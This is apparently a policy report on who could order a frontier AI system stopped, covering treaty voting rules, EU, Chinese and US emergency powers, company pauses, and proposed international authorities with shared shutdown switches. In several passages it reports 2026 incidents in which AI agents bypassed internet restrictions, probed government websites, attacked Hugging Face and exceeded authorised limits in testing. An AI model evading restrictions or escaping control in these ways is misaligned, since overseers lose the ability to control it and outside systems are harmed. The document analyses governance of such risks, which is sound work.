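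The threat of inspection may prevent violations even if no one carries it out. Asada (2006), in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considers deterrence the system's central purpose. But he also calls the system's non-use one of its most immediate and serious problems, since a violator will not fear an inspection it never expects. Syria's record is hard to reconcile with effective deterrence. It joined the treaty in 2013, and investigators found that its forces used chemical weapons again in later years. After an attack in the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

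After so long without a request, members have neglected the practical arrangements. The OPCW reported that by 31 May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. It warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. A state may be bound to admit inspectors within hours but unready to receive them. A frontier AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring routine drills, and by letting the authority's own staff request an inspection so that no government has to make the accusation.

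### How size and silence affect the odds

A simple model helps separate the effect of a body's size from the effect of its default rule. Suppose each member agrees to an emergency measure within a day with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members agree in time is 0.95^*n*, which is about 90 per cent for two members, 46 per cent for 15, and 1 in 20,000 for 193.

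Suppose that most of the members who fail to agree are late, because they can't reach a minister or their lawyers want another day. If each member has only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, and silence counts as consent, the chance that none of the *n* members blocks the measure is 0.99^*n*. In the third row of the table, each member has the original 0.95 chance of agreeing, but only a majority is needed.

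| Rule | 2 members | 15 members | 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must say yes within a day | 90% | 46% | 0.005% |
| Goes ahead unless someone objects | 98% | 86% | 14% |
| More than half must say yes within a day | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Under majority rule, a large body is no less likely to decide in time than a small one, because a few late members make no difference. Most of the delay that critics attribute to size therefore comes from requiring everyone's consent. The Security Council falls between majority rule and unanimity. If we treat every failure to agree as a "no" vote, its chance of deciding in time is about 77 per cent, almost entirely because any of the five permanent members can block a decision by voting against it.

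The default matters most when members disagree. If all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council could vote on an inspection, and each was equally likely to be for or against it, the chance of getting the 31 votes needed to stop it would be about 1 in 1,400, so it would almost certainly proceed. If the rule instead required 31 votes in favour, the inspection would have that same small chance of going ahead. On the same assumption about voting, a council using the test-ban treaty's rule would approve about 13 per cent of requests.

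Governments consult allies, receive the same intelligence and often vote in blocs, so their decisions are not independent. If 193 states voted in ten blocs, each of which agreed with probability 0.95, the chance of unanimity would rise from almost nothing to 60 per cent. But two rivals may find it harder to agree than 30 allies, since one may object to a measure merely because the other proposed it. Shared information can also lead everyone to the same mistake, so a near-certain majority in the model is less certain in practice. The voting rule also changes behaviour, because a government that knows its consent is essential can hold out for something unrelated, as happened with the mention of the WHO in 2020.

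The General Assembly tried treating silence as consent that same spring, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. Its president could circulate a draft and give members at least 72 hours to object. The Assembly used this procedure to adopt a resolution on global solidarity against Covid-19 on 2 April 2020, three months before the Security Council agreed on its ceasefire text. A competing draft from Russia failed because several countries objected. This procedure speeds up decisions that nobody strongly opposes, but any member can still block a decision unless the rules require more than one objection.

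### The Emergency Platform

Guterres's proposal for an "Emergency Platform" was the clearest recent test of whether states would delegate a general emergency power. He suggested it in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on reforming the UN, for crises that affect many countries and many parts of life at once. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) set out the details. The platform would be a set of protocols, with no permanent staff or building. The Assembly would give the Secretary-General a "standing authority" to activate it.

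The trigger was a "complex global shock", an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. Guterres gave the pandemic and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as examples, and listed large-scale disruption in cyberspace among possible future ones. He wanted to judge each case by its severity, reach and complexity, and by whether existing bodies could cope. He would consult the president of the Assembly, relevant governments and UN agencies, and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council before deciding, but none of them could block his decision.

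Activation would have allowed him to bring together governments, international banks, companies and experts, press them for commitments and publicise whether they kept their promises. It would not have let him give orders. Each platform would have run for a limited period, which he could have extended on his own authority, and he would have reported regularly to the Assembly.

Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, identifies China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, as the strongest critics of the proposed UN emergency platform, although none rejected the idea entirely. Some governments worried that the platform would be used to intervene in their internal affairs. Others suspected that a crisis would count as global only when it hurt rich countries, and some wanted fixed numerical triggers so that the Secretary-General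 could not choose crises for political reasons. Critics also asked for a firm ending, so that no emergency would become permanent, and pointed out that the proposal included no new money.

Another objection was that the Secretary-General didn't need the new power, and the proposal itself gave this some support. In April 2022 Guterres had set up a group of leaders to respond to rising food, energy and financing costs, and the Assembly had welcomed it the following month. If he could already do this, a formal mandate would add predictability and some political weight, but it would also provoke a debate about sovereignty that he had avoided by improvising.

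Governments negotiated the proposal as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform. Elena Kosolapova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development explained in advance that they were to settle the text by consensus. The need for consensus gave determined critics considerable influence, even though most members viewed the platform positively. Hoffman reproduces two of the drafts, and the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) contains the final wording.

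| Text | What it would have the Secretary-General do |
|---|---|
| Proposal, March 2023 | Hold standing authority to activate the platform |
| Draft, May 2024 | Convene platforms in future shocks and develop protocols for them |
| Draft, July 2024 | Develop protocols with member states, including criteria for starting and ending platforms |
| Final Pact, September 2024 | "Consider approaches" to a stronger UN response, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states |

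The final text, Action 54, contains no platform, protocols or new authority. It states that national ownership and consent will guide any response, and that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock. A few weeks earlier, Hoffman had predicted that governments would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. They didn't, although the Pact was easy to misread as creating one. Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024) reported that it included measures for "an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks".

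A few states objected even to this text. Russia proposed an amendment stressing that the UN must not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. *Seventy-ninth Session* (2024), an account of the meeting, records that the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The margin suggests that the seven could not have defeated a stronger text in an ordinary vote, but it does not show that 143 governments would have supported the original platform. The UN's follow-up has been modest. *Action 54(a)*, a UN page that tracks the commitment, lists an internal task team and a short discussion paper from the first half of 2025, followed by consultations with governments planned for the end of that year.

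### What governments wanted in return

The most powerful states usually accept a fast procedure only if it protects them from its worst consequences. In 1945, at the San Francisco conference that finalised the UN Charter, smaller countries led by Australia tried to limit the veto. The great powers refused. Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft and told the others that they could have a Charter with the veto or none at all. The smaller countries accepted a Security Council that could act quickly against them but not against its five permanent members, because they wanted those members in the organisation.

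The chemical weapons treaty binds strong and weak states more equally, but the United States, its strongest supporter, became cautious once it considered its own position. In 1984 it proposed challenge inspections, which would take place at short notice with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union resisted until 1987, then accepted the principle. Foreign inspectors at secret American sites now seemed a real prospect, and in 1991 Washington and three allies proposed giving the host more control over access. The final treaty lets a country protect sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons. Mathews lists challenge inspections among the disputes that negotiators thought might sink the whole treaty.

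Members could accept the fast default partly because an inspection establishes facts and does not punish anyone. Also, only members can trigger an inspection, and they all have the same right to do so. The Emergency Platform would have let the Secretary-General decide when to activate it. That difference can't fully explain why it failed, since governments had already let the head of the WHO declare health emergencies, and the Secretary-General's powers would have been no more binding.

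The difference in scope may matter more. The WHO's power covers only the spread of disease, and states agreed to it two years after the SARS outbreak, when they knew what they were preparing for. Guterres deliberately left the kind of crisis open because nobody knows which one will come next. That made sense as preparation, but he was asking governments to approve a role in situations they could not picture, at a time when they trusted one another less. An emergency power over frontier AI would probably be easier to negotiate if it covered a few named dangers and specific measures rather than any serious AI crisis. States that host the leading developers would still want to know how often it could be used against them and what inspectors or officials would be allowed to see.

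## Who can order a frontier AI system stopped today?

No international body can order a frontier AI system stopped. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, comes closest, because it can keep a model off the market in 27 countries. China's internet regulator can suspend a service for the Chinese public, and the US government has several older emergency laws it can try to apply to a developer. These powers mostly concern models that people can already use. The agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 came from models in training or testing, and only the companies running the agents stopped them.

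### One office acting for 27 states

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing case of many states delegating decisions about frontier AI to one office. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted it in June 2024. It puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Act covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

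These rules took years to write. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released 19 months later, which prompted lawmakers to add rules on general-purpose models. The Commission could enforce those only from 2 August 2026. This supports the worry that a broad body may not finish its rules before it needs them. Now that the office has the rules, how fast it can act depends on which power it uses.

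| Power | Condition | Time in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check compliance with the Act | The Commission sets a deadline |
| Evaluate the model | Information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Request safety measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | None |
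| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Order interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | None |
| Fine the company | Breach of the Act, or refusal of a request | At least 21 days for the company to reply |

In the Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* contain the first four powers. The Commission doesn't have to use them in order. It needs an evaluation before it requests measures against a systemic risk, but under Article 93 it can request a withdrawal or recall without one. Formally it only makes a request, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may talk to the company first, and if the company offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

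Member governments have little power to restrain the Commission in a particular case. Each has a representative on an AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto.

The European Commission's urgent route is to order interim measures under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may issue an order by its own decision before it opens formal proceedings, and the regulation gives keeping a model off the market as an example. The article that creates this power requires no hearing beforehand, sets no end date for the measures, and contains nothing that would stop the Commission from acting within a day.

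A court might strike down the power. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected to the draft, arguing that EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems, not against the general-purpose models underneath them. It also argued that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements, and that blocking one model could affect many products built on it. The Commission then extended the minimum time for a company to answer its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, but kept the interim measures.

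The objection has some force, because the two articles of the Act that the regulation cites as its main legal basis concern the procedures for evaluations and fines. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request a model's withdrawal, though a request backed by a later fine is weaker than an immediate order. A ruling might come only years later, as it did in the Credit Suisse case. A legal challenge in the EU does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so an interim measure could stay in force throughout an emergency even if judges later annulled it.

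### Alerts from the scientific panel

Independent experts can press the European Commission to act. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 members, including at least one from each member state with a qualified applicant.

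An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes when every seat is filled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the panel adopt rules that count silence as agreement, which could make a majority easier to reach. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and must inform the Board before using them. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives an answer. It can also close the alert without acting. This process is too slow for a crisis that lasts hours, but the Commission can also act without an alert.

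### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. One set of questions concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

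Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. She spoke about escaped agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about their incidents, including how many had occurred and which were in Europe.

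She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said the first step is always to request information, and that a formal investigation could follow.

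The Commission sent those questions 96 days after its powers took effect, though it could have asked them sooner without every member government's approval. Some of this caution was reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped the agents involved. But an office that is still counting incidents after three months would find it hard to justify an emergency order on the first day of the next incident.

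The Act may not cover these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the scope of this exclusion. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. Even if the courts accept it, the Commission's power begins only after the escape, when the developer is probably the only party that can stop the system quickly.

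### China's four phases

In China, the same leadership writes the rules and directs the agencies that enforce them, so its system provides little evidence about whether a broad body can delegate. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials already use these four phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics.

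*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how China has extended the system to AI. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidance that applies the four phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of what users enter and what the model produces.

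The guidance helps companies prepare, but the power to stop a service comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, so the default is to wait for approval. Since November 2025, China has also required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours.

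Chinese regulators moved quickly in early 2026, when technology companies and local governments in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or other important data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Restricting the software that public bodies use is easier than making a private developer shut down its best model.

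The Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes ways to fill part of this gap. Its suggestions for the response phase include suspending a company's internal access to a critically dangerous model. It also recommends that computing providers watch for models that copy themselves without permission.

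### American laws written for other emergencies

The US government has no power designed to stop a dangerous AI system. The export-control law behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricts what foreigners can receive, so it would be poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States or a model that only Americans used.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used powers derived from this law to ban software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky could keep providing updates to existing customers until 29 September.

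The government could try to exclude a Chinese AI model in the same way, but the law exempts "informational materials". Two federal judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a developer might argue that it covers a model's answers too. The government would also struggle to show that the threat came from abroad if an American company's model escaped by accident.

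Two older laws could let the president act against a developer less directly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. He might use it to take computing capacity away from a developer, but the law's main purpose is to increase production for national defence. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close wire communication facilities if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Lawyers have long disputed how much of the internet this power covers, and closing a network could harm far more people than the AI system did.

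State laws require developers to share information but do not authorise anyone to shut down a model. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The maximum fines are $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

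In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which each company accepts internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might notice a problem before a government would, but would depend on the company to act on the warning.

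### A line between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

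A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Beijing could have told Washington that the attack was an accident. But neither government has agreed to stop a system at the other's request, and the channel helps only once someone knows whose system is responsible. Every other country still depends on what those two choose to share.

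### The stops that companies made themselves

Developers made the fastest stops of 2026, and some stops covered much more than the tests that had gone wrong. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

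OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports these events in this order, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) links the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

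OpenAI said it would resume training only once confident it had additional safeguards. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

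No government or international body had to vote on any of these measures. The companies owned or controlled the machines, knew which runs were risky and could act before lawyers had settled whose rules applied. They chose how much to stop and when to start again. No outside authority could have forced either company to continue its pause.

A company can change a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It gave problems of collective action as a reason. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The August pauses are consistent with this change, because repairing some training environments for a few weeks sets a company back much less than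 halting development until it has solved a hard safety problem. An outside authority would matter most for the longer kind of halt, which competition gives a company the strongest reason to avoid.

### What a government would need besides the power

Stopping a system takes more than legal authority. In an August pilot, described in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what else a government would need. They listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a model in public use. They then rated some of these against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI.

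For each scenario, the team judged whether each capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated, with no realistic substitute for any of the 12, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of having them all (0.9^12).

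The team also found a gap between what each kind of scenario demanded and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. These differences are plausible, because governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity teams, but few have tried to contain an AI system against its developer's wishes or without the developer's help.

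These figures are tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used no panel of outside experts. Mengesha and colleagues call the collection underpowered and say they do not hold the results strongly. They also chose the scenarios themselves, picking varied and severe ones rather than the most likely. A different team might therefore find fewer capabilities indispensable.

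The pilot's comparison of coordination with containment is useful even if the exact numbers are wrong. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in a wide range of scenarios. But when the team counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis without doing severe harm, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off a deployed model in 32 per cent. A government with meetings, contacts and reporting deadlines but no way to contain a model may be well prepared for many problems and still fail in the worst ones.

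Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments take two inexpensive steps before a crisis. The first is to name the institution that will lead the response to each type of emergency. The second is to check whether that institution's working relationships with developers, computing providers and allied regulators are good enough to rely on. The Commission already has a legal lead role for general-purpose models, but its questions in November suggest it still has work to do on the second.

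## What emergency authorities have been proposed for advanced AI, and how would they work?

Researchers have proposed several international authorities that could stop a frontier AI system, but no government has adopted any of them. The most detailed plans would put either two or nine governments in charge. The plan with the widest membership, a platform under the United Nations, is the least clear about how orders would be enforced.

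### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete text. The researchers work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction, and they think nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would therefore stop countries from building more capable general-purpose models, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing ones.

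The treaty bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. To make these limits enforceable, members must keep every sizeable cluster of AI chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

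An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. Other countries may join the treaty and send a representative to the division that controls research. The council may invite some of them to its debates, but they cannot vote there unless the council makes them members.

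The technical body can act in an emergency before the council meets. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. When delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that members must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

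Either the United States or China can veto a decision by the technical body. The draft sets no waiting period, so either government could apparently cancel an emergency change on the day it took effect. If neither objects, the change stands for 30 days, after which it needs approval from both.

### An invented crisis under the draft treaty

Suppose the treaty is in force and a Brazilian company has approval to train a model for chemistry research, using 10^23 operations.

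- Day 1: Staff of the technical body test a partly trained copy and find that it can plan and carry out attacks on computer networks, which no model of its size should be able to do. They order the company to pause. Inspectors at the data centre confirm that afternoon that the run has stopped.
- Day 2: Engineers discover that the company combined several permitted techniques in a way that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. Eight other approved runs use the same combination, including two in China and one in the United States. The technical body pauses all of them as a class.
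- Day 3: The treaty's thresholds are now ten times too loose. The Director-General lowers the ban to 10^23 operations and the level that requires approval to 10^21. Both changes bind every member immediately.
- Day 5: China complains that the pause is delaying a medical model. It could veto the pause, the new thresholds or both, but decides to wait for more test results.
- Day 8: The United States suspects that another member country is hiding a training run, and sends it an inquiry. The country has five days to respond. A short-notice inspection would need the approval of both council members.
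- Day 13: The reply is due.
- Day 33: The new thresholds lapse unless Washington and Beijing both approve them. The pauses have no end date, so they continue until the technical body considers the runs safe or a council member vetoes them.

The first order takes hours because the authority already has the power, the test results and people on site. The thresholds are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same chips could reach the new threshold of 10^21 in under 18 hours. The change would affect many small owners, and the Director-General would have no quick way of knowing who was breaking the law.

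The power to pause also covers training runs and does not mention models in use. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the technical body could have used this power to halt the tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. They rely on the training ban to keep very dangerous models from being built.

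### When the host government refuses

If the Brazilian company ignored the order, Brazil's government would have to stop the company, since every party promises to prevent forbidden training on its territory. If the government also refused, the council could call for sanctions or require Brazil to give up AI hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty.

The council might eventually be able to switch off the chips itself. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the methods the treaty would permit when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. However, an owner could exploit security flaws in current chips. Drawing on earlier research, the researchers expect that controls able to resist a capable government's secret attempts to bypass them would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the technical body would need inspectors on site to confirm that a facility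 had powered down.

These measures work poorly against the United States or China. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block a decision to disable its own chips or condemn its conduct. The remaining option is the "protective actions" MIRI describes, which any party may take on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They range from trade restrictions to a targeted cyber or military attack on the facility. A country may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. It must explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous project stops. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but if one of the two founding members had attacked the other, both would take part in that review.

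Most frontier AI comes from these two countries, so in the most important cases enforcement depends on threats that each could already make against the other. The treaty may make those threats more credible, because inspections would reveal a violation earlier and concentrated chips would be easier to disable. A country must also give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and during that year it must cooperate with measures to ensure that it cannot build superintelligence after it leaves.

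Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the council small, arguing that the agreement will be most responsive and flexible if few parties must agree to changes. They expect other countries to join for security and access to AI chips. In effect, they accept the speed objection and give most countries no decision rights. Their draft is good evidence that a standing authority could be fast and powerful on paper, but it does not show how one could answer to a broad body. If the council expanded under its current rules, each new member would gain a veto.

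### Votes by shareholding

William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project includes more countries, though with heavily weighted votes. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite communications organisation that governments set up in 1964. The version Forethought published has nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

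Members vote according to their shares. The United States holds 52 per cent, and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, which mainly means not training frontier models without permission. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The table assumes that countries hold every share.

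| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, with one founder of nine |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |

The United States can decide ordinary matters alone, and no vote can pass without it. The founders together have 67 per cent of the vote, barely above the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If even one of the larger founders is absent or undecided, the others have to find votes among countries that joined later, so a major decision could be slow even in this small group.

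Whether the United States could reach the threshold alone also depends on who buys the shares. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds. The only check on it would then be the requirement that six founders approve. MacAskill's main proposal includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The appendix also counts enforcement as a major decision, so under its rules the project could not vote to punish a member without American support.

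Stopping a training run in an emergency does not appear on either list of major decisions. The United States could presumably order a stop by itself within minutes. The other founders could never outvote it to order one, but under MacAskill's proposal the leaders of every founder would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Half of the computing would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. He wants the switches mainly to deter the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

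Most of the world would have very little say. Half of the shares reserved for countries in good standing are split equally among them, so if 180 countries qualified, each would receive less than 0.03 per cent from that half. The other half is allocated by population. Only countries that supply more than 1 per cent of the investment get a board seat. MacAskill concedes that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

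### A pause that begins before the delegates meet

MacAskill has separately proposed a global convention that would meet when AI crossed a defined threshold. In a note on the plan, Forethought describes this threshold as the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold, using technical tests, investment figures and economic data as guidelines.

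The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made its declaration. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing a rival's model. During the month, the delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, including limits on further AI development, new weapons and claims to resources in space.

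The plan would quickly pause the most dangerous work so that a slower body has time to meet. A standing panel would have only one power, to declare that the trigger has occurred. Delegates would then decide what to do during the pause, rather than vote years earlier on rules for systems they could hardly imagine. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to letting many countries take part in a decision during the emergency.

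But countries that take part may not get a vote. MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions, because he thinks a plan giving others more power would be much less feasible. The default also favors the United States, because the pause ends after a month unless the convention is extended. Countries that want restrictions have to win agreement before that deadline, while the United States can wait.

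MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would not help if AI advanced explosively over days or weeks, though he considers this very unlikely. The pause could begin as soon as the panel declared the threshold crossed, but only if governments had agreed to this beforehand. If the leading country were only a few months ahead, it might be unwilling to accept even a one-month pause. He suggests that AI researchers could hold the United States to its promise by pledging to stop working if the government broke it.

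A reader of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the panel might declare an explosion when none was happening. The reader also worried that governments would neglect gradually growing dangers while waiting for a dramatic moment that never came. Declaring too early would waste a month and probably destroy the panel's credibility. If the panel waits too long, one country may already be too powerful to bargain with, so MacAskill wants the threshold set early enough to avoid this.

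### How shared shutdown keys could work

MacAskill does not say how the founders' switches would work. In the simplest arrangement, each country posts staff at the others' data centres with the authority and the physical means to cut the power. These staff could act within minutes, as long as the host country let them reach the switch.

A second method is a digital stop command. The chips run normally until they receive a message signed with a founder's secret key, and then they shut down. The host could defeat this by blocking the message. To prevent that, engineers could design chips that run only while they hold a current permit. If all nine founders had to sign a new permit every 24 hours, any of them could stop the chips by declining to sign, and the host could not keep them running by cutting the data centre's connection. However, a stop could take up to a day, and a technical failure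 in one capital could shut everything down.

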